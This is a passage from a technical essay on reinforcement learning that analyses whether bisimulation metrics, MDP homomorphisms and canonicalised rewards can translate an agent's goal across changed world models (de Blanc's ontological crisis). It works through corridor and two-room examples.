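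This result also provides a faster way to calculate the metric. The game is a robust MDP, in which an agent plans for the worst transition probabilities within some range, and an algorithm called robust policy iteration solves such problems in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. Pérez tested it on Frozen Lake, a standard test environment where an agent crosses a grid with holes in it. On a 5 × 5 grid, the best version of the algorithm took 12 seconds on average, while the usual repetition took 333 seconds. On a 10 × 10 grid, the times were 314 and 5,298 seconds. On a 20 × 20 grid, which has 400 cells and therefore 160,000 pairs of cells, the new method ran out of memory and the old one had not finished after two hours.

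Estimating the transition probabilities from samples can be even harder. Tao and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy. For models with 20 states, rewards that differ by at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the distances can't exceed 10, and the formula requires about 6 million samples for each state and action to estimate them all to within 1 with 95% confidence.

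### What a small distance guarantees

If two states are close, their optimal values must also be close. Tao and colleagues prove that

|V₁*(s) − V₂*(s')| ≤ d(s, s')

where V₁* and V₂* are the optimal values in the two models. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. Suppose the bound holds with n steps left, and consider taking the same action in both states with n + 1 steps left. The immediate rewards differ by at most |R₁ − R₂|. A transport plan pairs old next states with new ones, so the difference in expected future value is at most the cost of the plan. This is true of the cheapest plan too, so the action's values in the two states differ by at most the expression inside the metric's formula. Since this holds for every action, it also holds for the best ones.

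The converse does not hold, since cell 4 and E have equal optimal values. The optimal values of cell 1 and A differ by 0.73, while their distance is 3.84.

A second theorem concerns policy transfer, in which an agent reuses a policy from one model in another. Let f map each new state to an old one, and let the agent do in s' what its old policy π does in f(s'). The largest loss from any new state, compared with the best new policy, is at most

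(2/(1 − γ)) × max d(f(s'), s') + ((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) × (largest loss of π in the old model)

where the first maximum is over all new states. The bound is tightest when f sends each new state to its nearest old one. In the corridor, that makes the largest distance 3.84, between A and cell 1. The old policy "always step right" loses nothing in the old corridor, so the bound is 20 × 3.84, or about 77. This is tighter than the bound of 180 for approximate homomorphisms but still far above 10, the most that any policy can earn.

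Tao and colleagues tested their bounds on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action can lead to half of the states. They ran 100 trials for each of nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9. For policy transfer, they compared the bound with the true loss and with an earlier measure by Song and colleagues, which uses a similar metric but has no proven guarantee. The earlier measure was sometimes smaller than the true loss, but the new bound never was, consistent with the theorem.

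They also replaced the rewards and transitions of half the states with those of representative states, as an agent would when merging them. In other trials, they added random noise to the transition probabilities. The new bounds on the resulting errors were much tighter than the older ones. For merged states, part of this improvement follows from the formulas. If σ is the largest distance between a state and its representative, the older bound on the error in the distances is 2σ(2 + γ)/(1 − γ), and the new one is at most 2σ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the new bound is at least 2.9 times smaller. These trials show that the new bounds are valid and tighter than the older ones, but they don't test whether the metric matches states sensibly when two models have different states.

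If the two models share their states, we might expect each state to be at distance zero from itself. Tao and colleagues show that this is guaranteed only when the models are identical, and they bound the distance otherwise by

(1/(1 − γ)) × max { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a)| + (γR̄/(1 − γ)) × TV }

where the maximum is over states and actions, R̄ is the largest difference between any old and any new reward for the same action, and TV is the total variation between the old and new transition probabilities. Suppose the agent in the two-room world learns that "switch" fails one time in ten and leaves it where it is. Its goal is still to be in x. The bound is 9, and the actual distance between the old x and the new x is 4.74, almost half the maximum. The cause is again a worst-case sequence of actions. If the agent keeps switching, each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the old and new copies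 in different rooms, which are 10 apart. The optimal value of x remains 10, because an agent in x should never switch.

Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, call this tendency pessimism. They use a bisimulation metric to choose which actions to copy from the solution of a small task to a larger one, and report that less pessimistic variants of the metric led to better transfer. Transfer also worked better when they included actions that last several steps than when they used only single-step actions. According to Tao and colleagues, the paper's theoretical guarantee covers only the transfer of an optimal policy and reflects the effect of only one step.

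Another way to reduce pessimism is to fix a policy and compare only what happens under it. Tao and colleagues define an "on-policy" version of their metric that averages each state's rewards and transitions over the policy's choices. For "always step right", the distance is 0 between cell 4 and E and 0.73 between cell 1 and A, which is exactly the difference in their values. But for "always step left", cells 1, 2 and 3 are at distance 0 from A, B, C and D, because an agent walking left from any of them never receives a reward. The on-policy version gives useful distances only if the agent already knows which policy matters, and in an ontological crisis, which policy matters depends on the reward the agent has yet to choose.

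### Matching actions as well as states

The metrics so far compare each action only with the action of the same name. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden relax this restriction in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* with lax bisimulation, which lets each action in one state match any action in the other. Two states in the same block must still have matching rewards and transition probabilities. They prove that two states are lax bisimilar if and only if some MDP homomorphism sends them to the same state.

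To measure this, they first define the distance between two state-action pairs as the difference in reward plus the discounted transport distance. For each action available in either state, they find the closest action available in the other. The distance between the states is the largest of the distances between these matched actions, known as the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of actions. This distance is never larger than the original bisimulation distance but still bounds the difference in optimal values. Tao and colleagues extend the lax version to two models, which may also have different actions.

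Taylor and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a cross-shaped environment that has a central cell with a reward of 1 and four arms of six cells each. The agent moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.8. Walking south down the northern arm is equivalent to walking north up the southern one, but ordinary bisimulation treats all 25 cells as different. When the researchers merged cells separated by small lax distances, the number of blocks quickly fell to six or seven, close to the natural grouping of one block for the centre and one for each distance from it.

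In the corridor, lax matching leaves all 20 distances in the table unchanged, because an agent never does better by matching a step left with a step right. But it does change which goals fit the old one. Suppose the new reward is 1 in A instead of E. If "left" may match "right", the new corridor is the mirror image of the one with the reward in E, so A is 2.52 from cell 4, as E was. Under the strict metric, A would be 9 from cell 4, because stepping left keeps the agent in A but takes it out of cell 4. The agent can rule out this reversed matching by using prior knowledge to limit which actions may match, as Taylor and colleagues allow.

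### The matching follows the reward

To calculate any of these distances, the agent needs a reward on the new states. In policy transfer, the new task already has one. In an ontological crisis, the agent has to supply a candidate, and the nearest old cells then depend on the candidate it supplies:

| Old reward | New reward | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in cell 4 | 1 in E | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
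| 1 in cell 1 | 1 in A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in cell 4 | 1 in D and in E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in cell 4 | 0 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cell C, in the middle of the new corridor, shows the effect most clearly. With the reward at the right end of both corridors, C is 3.11 from cell 2 and 4.74 from cell 3. Moving both rewards to the left end swaps these distances, so C is now nearest to cell 3, even though the agent can still move in the same ways in each corridor. C is two steps from either end of the new corridor, while in the old corridor cell 2 is two steps from the right end and cell 3 is two steps from the left end. C is therefore nearest to the old cell that is equally far from the reward.

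The matching depends on the candidate reward as well as the agent's old goal. We might accept a matching that depended only on the old goal, since an agent that cares about the right end may reasonably line up the corridors there. But the first and third rows have the same old goal and differ only in the candidate. In the third row, where the new reward is 1 in both D and E, C is 3.84 from cell 3 and 4.74 from cell 2. Matching each new cell to the nearest old one now lines up the left ends, and both D and E match cell 4. If the agent translates its old reward along this matching, it gets a reward of 1 in D and E, which is the candidate it started with. In the same way, the matching in the first row gives back that row's candidate, a reward of 1 in E alone.

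The lax metric extends this to the translated goals of all four approximate maps, which are to be in E, in D or E, in A, and in A or B. If we use any of these goals as the new reward, the nearest old cells under the lax metric reproduce the map that goal came from. The agent therefore can't use the matching to choose among the four goals, because each goal produces a matching that supports it.

Not every candidate leads back to itself, though. If the new reward is zero everywhere, each new cell is 7.29 from cell 1 and further from every other old cell. All five new cells therefore match cell 1, whose old reward is zero, so the translated reward is also zero everywhere. But if the new reward is 0.1 everywhere, no translation of the old reward can reproduce it exactly, because each old cell has a reward of either 0 or 1. All policies are still equally good under the translated reward, as they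 were under the candidate, so both rewards have the same effect on what the agent does.

In *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) show why rewards have this role. They study Markov chains, which are models without actions, and allow the two chains to have different states. Their general framework starts with a chosen ground cost, which measures how different any state of one chain is from any state of the other at a single moment. The distance between the chains is the lowest expected discounted total of this cost over all ways of running them side by side without letting either depend on the other's future. They prove that this distance equals the bisimulation metric if the ground cost is the difference in rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ.

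The transition probabilities determine how differences in reward spread from one state to another, but they can't create a difference on their own. If we remove the rewards from both corridors, every old cell is at distance zero from every new one. The metric then doesn't distinguish a cell beside a wall from one in the middle, although the agent could tell them apart by trying to move.

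## Why a bisimulation distance is not a distance between values

A bisimulation metric can't be used to choose a new reward by matching states, but it might still measure value change. Given a candidate reward for the new model, an agent could calculate the distances between old and new states and combine them into a single number. If that number measured how much the agent's values had changed, the agent could choose the candidate with the smallest one. But such a measure should be zero exactly when two rewards express the same preferences. This is easy to check in the two-room world, where we can change the reward and keep the rooms and actions the same.

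### Identical preferences, large distances

The old reward is 1 in x and 0 in y. Doubling it to 2 in x and 0 in y leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. But an agent that stays in x now receives 1 more at every step, so the distance between x under the old reward and x under the new one is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Multiplying the old reward by 100 instead would give a distance of 990.

Potential shaping has a similar effect. Let the potential be k in x and 0 in y, where k is positive:

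| Step | Old reward | Shaped reward | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, stay | 1 | 1 − 0.1k | 0.1k |
| x, switch | 1 | 1 − k | k |
| y, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y, switch | 0 | 0.9k | 0.9k |

The differences add up fastest if the agent keeps switching. Their discounted total is then 1.81k/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.53k. This is the distance from x to itself, and it grows without limit as k grows. The metric adds up the sizes of the differences without their signs, whereas in the agent's actual returns the loss of k on leaving x and the later gain of 0.9k on leaving y largely cancel.

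With k = 10, shaping also changes which old room is nearest to each new one. The new x is 95.3 from the old x but 85.3 from the old y, and the new y is 94.7 from the old y but 84.7 from the old x. Matching each new room with the nearest old one therefore swaps x and y. An agent that used this matching to translate its old reward would try to be in y, although the shaped reward expresses the same preference for x as the old one.

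These errors follow from the metric's main guarantee, that the distance between two states is at least the difference between their optimal values. Doubling the reward raises the optimal value of x from 10 to 20, so any distance with this guarantee must put x under the doubled reward at least 10 from x under the original. Shaping lowers the optimal value of x by k, so any such distance must put the shaped and unshaped versions of x at least k apart. Letting actions match more freely, as the lax metric does, doesn't help, because Tao and colleagues prove the same bound for that metric.

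### Opposite preferences at distance zero

Now suppose the new reward is 1 in y and 0 in x. This reverses the agent's preferences, and the STARC distance between the two rewards is 2, the maximum. But the old x and the new y both have a reward of 1. In both, staying keeps the agent in place, and switching leads to a room with a reward of 0. The bisimulation distance between the old x and the new y is therefore 0. The distance between the old y and the new x is also 0, so the two MDPs match perfectly by this measure.

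The new MDP is the old one with the rooms' names swapped. A measure of value change should ignore names, but here the agent also knows that the old x and the new x are the same room. The metric doesn't use this fact, so it can't distinguish a change of names from a change of goal.

Exchanging states is harmless if it leaves both the transitions and the rewards unchanged. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) gives the example of three cells in a ring, with a reward function meant to make the agent visit the second cell often. Exchanging the first and third cells, along with left and right, changes neither the transitions nor the rewards, so the agent can treat those two cells as one. Rotating the ring, however, preserves only the transitions. It changes the goal from visiting the second cell to visiting the third, but the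 metric still matches the two goals perfectly.

The agent could avoid such matches by comparing each room only with itself. The distance between x before and after the reversal is then 10. But doubling the reward also gives a distance of 10, and shaping with a potential of 10 gives 95.3.

### One number for two models

To compare whole models, we have to combine the distances between their states. In *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2016) explain that a plain average doesn't work because even two identical models contain pairs of states that are far apart. In the two-room world, x and y are 10 apart, so averaging over all four pairs of rooms would give a distance of 5 between the model and itself.

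They propose two alternatives for measuring the distance between the two sets of states. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any state to the nearest state in the other set. The transport distance gives equal weight to every state within a model.

The Hausdorff distance depends entirely on the worst-matched state. Song and colleagues illustrate this with two four-cell mazes, one of which has an obstacle in one cell. The corresponding open cell in the other maze is at distance 20 from every cell of the maze with the obstacle, so the Hausdorff distance is 20. The transport distance is 8.75 because that cell has only a quarter of the weight.

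Equal weights create a different problem, because the distance then depends on how finely each model divides the world. If a new model splits x into nine rooms that all behave alike and have the same reward as x, every room has an exact counterpart in the old model, and the Hausdorff distance is 0. But the nine rooms together have 90% of the weight, while x has only 50% in the old model. The transport plan has to move the other 40% from y, which is 10 away, so the transport distance is 4.

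We could also compare only the starting states, using the transport distance between the two starting distributions. Other states then get no direct weight, but they still affect the distance if the agent can reach them. The distance between the old reward and its reverse is 10 if the agent starts in x, and 0 if it is equally likely to start in either room.

The table compares the old reward in the two-room world with four new rewards. The third column is also the distance between starting states when the agent starts in x.

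| New reward | Preferences | From x to itself | Hausdorff | Transport, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in x | Same | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Shaped with k = 10 | Same | 95.3 | 85.3 | 85 |
| 0 everywhere | None | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 1 in y | Opposite | 10 | 0 | 0 |

By all three measures, an agent that doubles its reward is thus as far from its original reward as one that has lost all its preferences. An agent that chose its new reward by minimizing the Hausdorff or transport distance could choose the opposite of its old goal.

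In the corridor, minimising these distances favours a compromise reward of 1 in E and 0.5 in D. Its Hausdorff distance from the old corridor is 2.63, compared with 3.84 for a reward of 1 in E alone and 4.74 for a reward of 1 in both D and E. The transport distance is also smaller for the compromise than for a reward in E alone (2.28 against 3.40). With either of the other two rewards, some sequence of steps makes the old and new rewards differ by 1 at every second step. The compromise minimises the worst-case mismatch by reducing these differences to 0.5, but nothing in the agent's old goal favours it. It makes pacing between C and D better than staying at the left end, while an agent that wants only to be in E should be indifferent between the two.

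### Predicting transfer

Song and colleagues designed their measures for transfer learning, to help choose which solved task an agent should reuse for a new one. They apply the measures only to pairs of models they call homogeneous. The two models must describe states in the same way, and their actions must correspond one to one. The models must also be "reward-linked", meaning that reaching the same goal or subgoal earns the same reward in both. This rules out doubling the reward for the same goal. It also assumes that we already know which goals in the new model match those in the old one, which an agent in an ontological crisis has yet to decide.

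The measures worked fairly well for transfer. Song and colleagues compared a 10 × 10 maze with 100 others that had randomly placed obstacles. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state, needed 20 rounds to solve the maze from scratch. Starting with values from the nearest maze cut this to 1 round, and starting with values from each of the next three nearest cut it to between 11 and 15. In a separate test, transfer generally became less helpful as the transport distance grew. The Hausdorff distance showed no such relationship, perhaps because single unusual states dominated it.

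The wider literature also treats these measures as predictors of transfer. In *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, Visús, García and Fernández (2021) write that, from a transfer point of view, the ultimate goal of all similarity metrics is to predict how much an agent would gain by using one task to learn another. Their two main groups are model-based measures, which compare the tasks themselves, and performance-based measures, which compare what agents learn from the tasks or how much transfer helps. They place bisimulation metrics in the first group, among the measures that use both transitions and rewards. They put measures that compare only rewards, including the work of Gleave and colleagues, in a separate category.

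For Visús and colleagues, a task distance has to meet weaker requirements than a measure of value change. It only has to rank tasks by similarity and need not be a metric in the mathematical sense. They say there is probably no single best measure, because each captures a different kind of similarity and its success depends on the transfer method. The most direct measure is the gain from transfer, but it is only available after the transfer, too late to help choose a task. Model-based measures are available earlier, but Visús and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantee that the most similar task is similar enough to help.

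Properties that look like faults in a measure of value change can be useful when an agent reuses what it has learned in a new task. If an agent has learned to stay in room x and leave room y, and a new task rewards it for being in y instead, it can swap the two rooms and reuse everything it knows, including its old values of 10 and 9. A distance of zero is therefore right. If the reward doubles, the old policy still works, but every value the agent copies is half what it should be. A large distance is reasonable if the agent plans to reuse its values, as it does in Song and colleagues' method.

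### Canonicalising the rewards first

Since STARC removes scale and shaping before it compares two rewards, an obvious fix is to do the same here. We canonicalise each reward in its own model, normalise it, and then apply the bisimulation metric to the results. This combination is our own, and we have tested it only on the small examples below.

We canonicalise the rewards using VAL with a policy that picks actions at random, then divide them by the range of returns that policies can earn. Exact maps preserve this range. In the two-room world, the range is 9 for an agent that starts in x, so the canonical rewards of +0.45 for steps that end in x and −0.45 for steps that end in y become +0.05 and −0.05.

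The doubled and shaped rewards now have the same form as the original, so x is at distance 0 from itself in both cases. The distance is 0.5 for a reward of zero everywhere and 1 for the opposite reward. The repaired metric orders the four new rewards correctly as long as we compare each room only with itself.

But VAL needs a reference policy, and "pick an action at random" may not mean the same thing in both models. Suppose the agent discovers that "stay" is two buttons with the same effect. Its goal hasn't changed, and neither have the returns it can earn. But a random policy now stays two-thirds of the time, which changes its value function. The canonical reward for staying in x falls from 0.45 to 0.43, and the one for leaving x falls from −0.45 to −0.86. If we match both new buttons to the old one, the distance between x in the old model and x in the new one is 0.45, nearly half of what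 a complete reversal of the agent's values would give.

The agent could use a random policy in the old model and its counterpart in the new one, but finding that counterpart requires knowing which actions and states correspond.

Baroncini and colleagues, looking for a faster way to solve MDPs, describe a canonical form that needs no chosen reference policy. Their method shapes the reward until the optimal value of every state is zero. The best action in each state then has a reward of zero, and every other action has zero or less. They prove that each family of rewards related by shaping contains exactly one such reward. In the two-room world, this canonical reward is 0 for each step that ends in x and −0.9 for each step that ends in y. Adding a second "stay" button doesn't affect it, because duplicating an action doesn't change any optimal value.

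With this form, after we divide by the range of returns, both the opposite reward and a reward of zero everywhere put x at a distance of 1 from itself. The metric therefore does not distinguish an agent with reversed preferences from one with none. VAL distinguishes them because it is linear and so gives opposite rewards canonical forms with opposite signs. Baroncini and colleagues' form is not linear, so STARC's theorems about regret also don't automatically apply to it.

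The opposite goals still match perfectly under either form, because canonicalising a reward and then exchanging the rooms gives the same result as exchanging the rooms and then canonicalising. When the new reward is 1 in y, the old x is therefore still at distance 0 from the new y, and the Hausdorff and transport distances between the two models are still 0.

Canonicalising can even remove information used in the matching. In both forms, the reward in the two-room world depends only on where a step ends. From either room, one action leads to x with the higher reward and the other leads to y with the lower one. The lax metric puts the two rooms at distance 0 because it can match staying in x with switching out of y. Before canonicalisation, it could separate them because their rewards differed. Canonicalisation removes the differences in value between states while keeping the differences between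 actions that matter for the policy ordering.

### When all the distances collapse

Bisimulation metrics also work poorly when rewards are rare. Researchers use them to train encoders, neural networks that turn an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers. The distance between two lists should match the bisimulation distance between the underlying states, so that the agent ignores details irrelevant to its task. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) studies one such method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, which uses an on-policy metric.

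An on-policy distance provably cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the largest difference between two states' expected rewards under the current policy. With our weights and γ = 0.9, the multiple is 10. If the policy earns the same reward from every state, all the distances are zero, whatever the transitions. The encoder may then give every state the same list of numbers. An agent that can't tell its states apart has little chance of finding a better policy, so it may never reach the rewards that would make the distances nonzero.

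They also show that, for deterministic transitions, the average distance is exactly this multiple of the average difference in reward if we draw pairs of states according to how often the agent visits them. An agent that always switches rooms in the two-room world spends half its time in each room. Two states drawn this way differ in reward by 0.5 on average, and their average distance is 5. An agent that always steps left in the old corridor eventually stays in cell 1, so both averages are 0.

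Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong note that the original metric doesn't have this weakness, because it considers every action, not just those the policy takes. But without any rewards, its distances are also all zero, as in the corridors.

Their remedies for collapse give the encoder other differences to learn from. One is an intrinsic reward for reaching states that the agent's model predicted badly. Another is inverse dynamics, which requires the encoder to keep enough information to infer which action took the agent from one state to the next. They also limit the size of the encoder's outputs, because errors in a learned transition model can make the distances grow without bound.

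They tested these changes on a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, with the range of rewarded angles cut to 1% of the original. Deep Bisimulation for Control struggled even without irrelevant inputs. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method that doesn't use bisimulation, solved the task but failed when its observations included added random numbers. The modified method with intrinsic rewards succeeded in both cases. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, every method without intrinsic rewards earned almost no reward. Intrinsic rewards worked only with the limit on the encoder's outputs, and adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and more stable.

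*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference in actual rewards with the difference in a learned model's predicted rewards. Its proof that the distances don't collapse assumes that these predictions contain random errors. States with the same actual reward can then remain apart because their predicted rewards differ.

These remedies may help an agent learn, but the distances they add don't represent its goals. An intrinsic reward separates states by how badly the agent predicted them, and errors in a predicted reward can also separate states. Inverse dynamics separates states by how actions move the agent between them, which the agent can learn without any reward.

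## Matching states by dynamics and observations instead of rewards

A bisimulation metric matches states partly by their rewards, so in an ontological crisis the matching depends on a reward that the agent has yet to choose. The natural remedy would be to ignore rewards and match old states with new ones by where the agent's actions lead. The agent would then transfer its old reward to the new states.

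### Without labels, every model has one state

Without rewards, a bisimulation relation only requires that any two states in the same block have the same probability of reaching each block under each action. Putting all of a model's states into a single block meets this requirement, because every action then leads from every state into that block with probability 1. All the model's states are therefore bisimilar.

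The same is true of homomorphisms. A map that sends every state to a single point preserves the transition probabilities of any model, so the old corridor, the new corridor and the two-room world all have the same one-state image. But a reward pulled back from that image is the same in every state, so it can't be higher at the right end of a corridor than at the left, or higher in room x than in room y.

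Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) mention this result in passing in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*. They study Markov chains in which each state has a label, which can be a reward, an observation or anything else that a matching method may use to tell states apart directly. If all the states have the same label, they are all bisimilar, so Fatmi and colleagues assume at least two labels from then on. They also show that, without discounting, the distance between two states is the lowest probability that two runs of the chain, one from each state, ever show different labels at the same step, when the runs' random moves can be coordinated. With only one label, the runs can't show different labels, so every distance is 0.

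The agent can avoid this collapse by adding labels that don't depend on rewards. It can also require the map to be nearly invertible, which rules out merging all the states because the original states couldn't then be recovered.

### Labels other than rewards

Wolfe and Barto (2006), in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, replace the reward function with an output function y, which gives an output for each state and action. The output might be a robot's location, for example. They call the result a controlled Markov process with output. A homomorphism between two such processes has to meet the usual condition on transitions, but it preserves outputs instead of rewards:

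ȳ(f(s), gₛ(a)) = y(s, a)

Any function r from outputs to numbers then defines a reward r(y(s, a)), and the same abstract model works for all rewards of this form. Wolfe and Barto say that the output function "supports" these rewards.

Their example is a binary counter with two actions, "add 1" and "subtract 1". The output is the third bit from the right, so only the last three bits matter, and they take values from 0 to 7. The output is 0 for values 0 to 3 and 1 for values 4 to 7. A homomorphism can reduce these eight states to four by pairing 0 with 3, 1 with 2, 4 with 7 and 5 with 6, and swapping the two actions in one state of each pair. For instance, subtracting 1 from 0 changes the output, as does adding 1 to 3.

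This four-state model can represent the goal of making the third bit 1, but not the goal of making the fourth bit 1 or the number even. If the output includes both the third and the fourth bit, the smallest model has 16 states and supports any goal about those two bits. Wolfe and Barto tested this with a ten-bit counter and a sequence of ten random goals. They compared their algorithm with a version of UTree, which groups states by value. The two reached similar peak performance. UTree's models were four or five states smaller, but it had to build a new one for each goal. The output-based model could be reused, and its performance dipped only at the start of the first few tasks. Their algorithm settled on the correct 16 states in 99 of 100 runs. In the other run, it included irrelevant bits and the model grew to 80 states.

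Wolfe and Barto note that the balance between a compact model and a reusable one depends on the outputs chosen. That choice also determines which values the agent can express. If every state has the same output, the model collapses to one state again, and the agent can't prefer one state to another. If each old state has its own output, the agent can express any reward over those states, but the new states have none of those outputs, so they can't be matched to old ones.

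Whether two things count as the same depends on the output too. In *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms*, Wolfe and Barto give two objects the same type if they have the same abstract model for a given output. Two objects may have the same type for tasks about location but different types for tasks about colour. To test for a match, Wolfe and Barto run a homomorphism-finding algorithm on several processes at once and check whether states from different processes end up in the same blocks. An agent could run this test on its old and new models, as long as both use the same set of outputs.

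The agent in de Blanc's corridor sees the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal can be stated as a reward of 1 for seeing the right end and 0 otherwise. The same rule gives 1 in E and 0 in the other new cells, and the agent can apply it without matching any cells. But this works only because the old goal can be restated as a goal about what the agent sees, a kind of goal de Blanc finds unsatisfactory. A goal of being in cell 3 can't be restated this way, because cells 2 and 3 look the same.

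To translate such a goal, the agent still needs a matching, but no exact matching exists, even with the observations as labels. If we sort the cells of both corridors into blocks, C is the only cell without a counterpart after two rounds. After four rounds, no old cell shares a block with a new one.

A metric does better. Calo and colleagues' framework lets us replace the difference in rewards in the bisimulation metric with a cost of 1 if the observations differ and 0 if they don't. With γ = 0.9, the nearest old cells are:

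| New cell | Nearest old cell | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.84 |
| B | 2 | 4.26 |
| C | 2 and 3, tied | 4.74 |
| D | 3 | 4.26 |
| E | 4 | 3.84 |

This matching lines up both ends of the corridors, and it stays the same for any new reward the agent considers. C is tied because each corridor is its own mirror image if we also swap left and right. The tie doesn't affect the goal of being at the right end, but it leaves a goal of being in cell 3 partly undetermined.

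Without discounting, a tiny change in a transition probability can greatly change the distance between two states. Fatmi and colleagues give an example in which two states are 0.05 apart, but any change in a certain transition probability, however small, makes the distance jump to 1. The change eventually leads the two runs to different labels, and without discounting a difference in the distant future counts as much as one now. An agent that estimates its transition probabilities from experience should therefore use a discounted distance, or check that small errors won't change the match.

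Labels can also disagree about which states match. Suppose the agent believes that x is warm and lit and that y is cold and dark, then learns that the warm room is actually dark and the cold room is lit. If it matches rooms by temperature, its reward for being in x becomes a reward for being in the warm room, but if it matches them by light, it becomes a reward for being in the cold room, which is the opposite goal. If both labels must agree, no states match. The transitions don't determine which match is right, because "stay" and "switch" work the same way in both rooms.

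### De Blanc's nearly invertible map

De Blanc uses observations as labels but still defines the goal on states. He describes a model with a table Tˣ for each action x, containing the probabilities of moving from any state to any other, and a table A of the probabilities of each observation in each state. We write T₀ and A₀ for the old model, and T₁ and A₁ for the new one.

His map φ sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities under that distribution. He wants φ to meet three conditions:

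1. It depends only on the structure of the two models, and the names of the states are irrelevant.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they are identical apart from the names of their states, φ is an isomorphism, a one-to-one match that preserves the structure.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly an isomorphism.

He regards the third as the one that matters in practice. Both models describe the same reality, so we can expect them to resemble it and therefore each other.

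An isomorphism is invertible, so de Blanc also looks for a second map, from old states to distributions over new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other with the help of the two maps:

- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ, for every action x.
- A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

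We read these products from right to left. The first product translates a new state into the old model, takes action x there and translates the result back, which should match the new model's direct prediction. In the second line, A₀φ translates a new state into the old model and then predicts what the agent will see.

To measure how close two predictions are, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

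D(P‖Q) = the sum over outcomes i of P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i))

It is zero if P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. P is always the model's own prediction, and Q is the one that goes through the maps. The method adds up the divergences for all states, actions and observations in both directions, and chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ with the smallest total. (His printed formula also applies φ⁻¹ to the result of A₀φ. That can't be right, since A₀φ gives probabilities of observations and φ⁻¹ translates states. The version above follows his explanation in words.)

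De Blanc searched for the best maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and makes small improvements until none is left. The search can stop at a solution that is only better than its neighbours, and his program found several of these. The best φ from ten runs was:

| Old cell | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
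| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows where φ sends a new cell. φ splits the middle cell, C, almost equally between cells 2 and 3, which tied in the observation-based metric. The old utility of 1 in cell 4 becomes 1 in E and 0 elsewhere, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition.

In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends 1 to A and 4 to E. It sends 2 to B with probability 0.715 and to C with probability 0.270, and it sends 3 to D with probability 0.715 and to C with probability 0.283. We can use both maps to check how well the old model predicts a step left from C. The first map sends C to cell 2 or 3 with probability about ½ each, and a step left then leads to cell 1 or 2. Translated back, this prediction gives A a probability of 0.51 and B only 0.355, although the step actually leads to B. The Kullback-Leibler divergence for this prediction is −ln 0.355, or about 1.04.

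De Blanc observes that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is a fair description of the old corridor, where each cell returns to itself with probability at least 0.85, but it overstates the recovery in the new one. There, the end cells return to themselves, and B and D do so with probability 0.715, but C does so with probability only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as B or D.

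Each of the four approximate homomorphisms between the corridors lines up one end and fails at one move. If we send C to cell 2 outright, de Blanc's map fails at two moves, stepping right from B and stepping left from C, so it fits the transitions less well. But it fits the observations better, because each of the other four maps sends at least one new cell to an old cell where the agent would see something different.

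Splitting a new cell between two old ones can also create new preferences. Suppose the old goal is to be in cell 3. The agent can't stay there, so its best option is to step out and back, and either direction is equally good. Under de Blanc's map, the new utility is 1 in D, 0.496 in C and 0 elsewhere, so the agent now prefers pacing between D and C to pacing between D and E.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. It also assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay fixed, and he leaves open what to do if they are replaced, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous. The sensors must stay fixed because the agent can compare A₀φ with A₁ only if the old and new observations mean the same thing. This is a reasonable assumption for a camera or thermometer that the agent keeps throughout, but less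 reasonable for an output such as "there is a carbon atom here", which the agent infers using the model it is replacing.

### Two perfect matches, opposite goals

Consider de Blanc's method in the two-room example, without observations. Suppose that the new model is the same as the old one, so the agent only has to recognise its own rooms. The old reward is 1 in x and 0 in y. The table shows the total divergence for three maps, with φ⁻¹ equal to φ in each case:

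| Where φ sends the new rooms | Total divergence | Translated reward |
|---|---|---|
| x to x, y to y | 0 | 1 in x, 0 in y |
| x to y, y to x | 0 | 0 in x, 1 in y |
| Both to x or y, probability ½ each | 5.55 | ½ in both |

The third map discards all information about which room the agent is in. It predicts a 50% chance of each room after every action, although the outcome is certain in the model. The method therefore avoids the collapse to a single state. But it can't choose between the first two maps, which both fit perfectly and translate the old reward into opposite rewards. The second desideratum doesn't distinguish them either, because both are isomorphisms.

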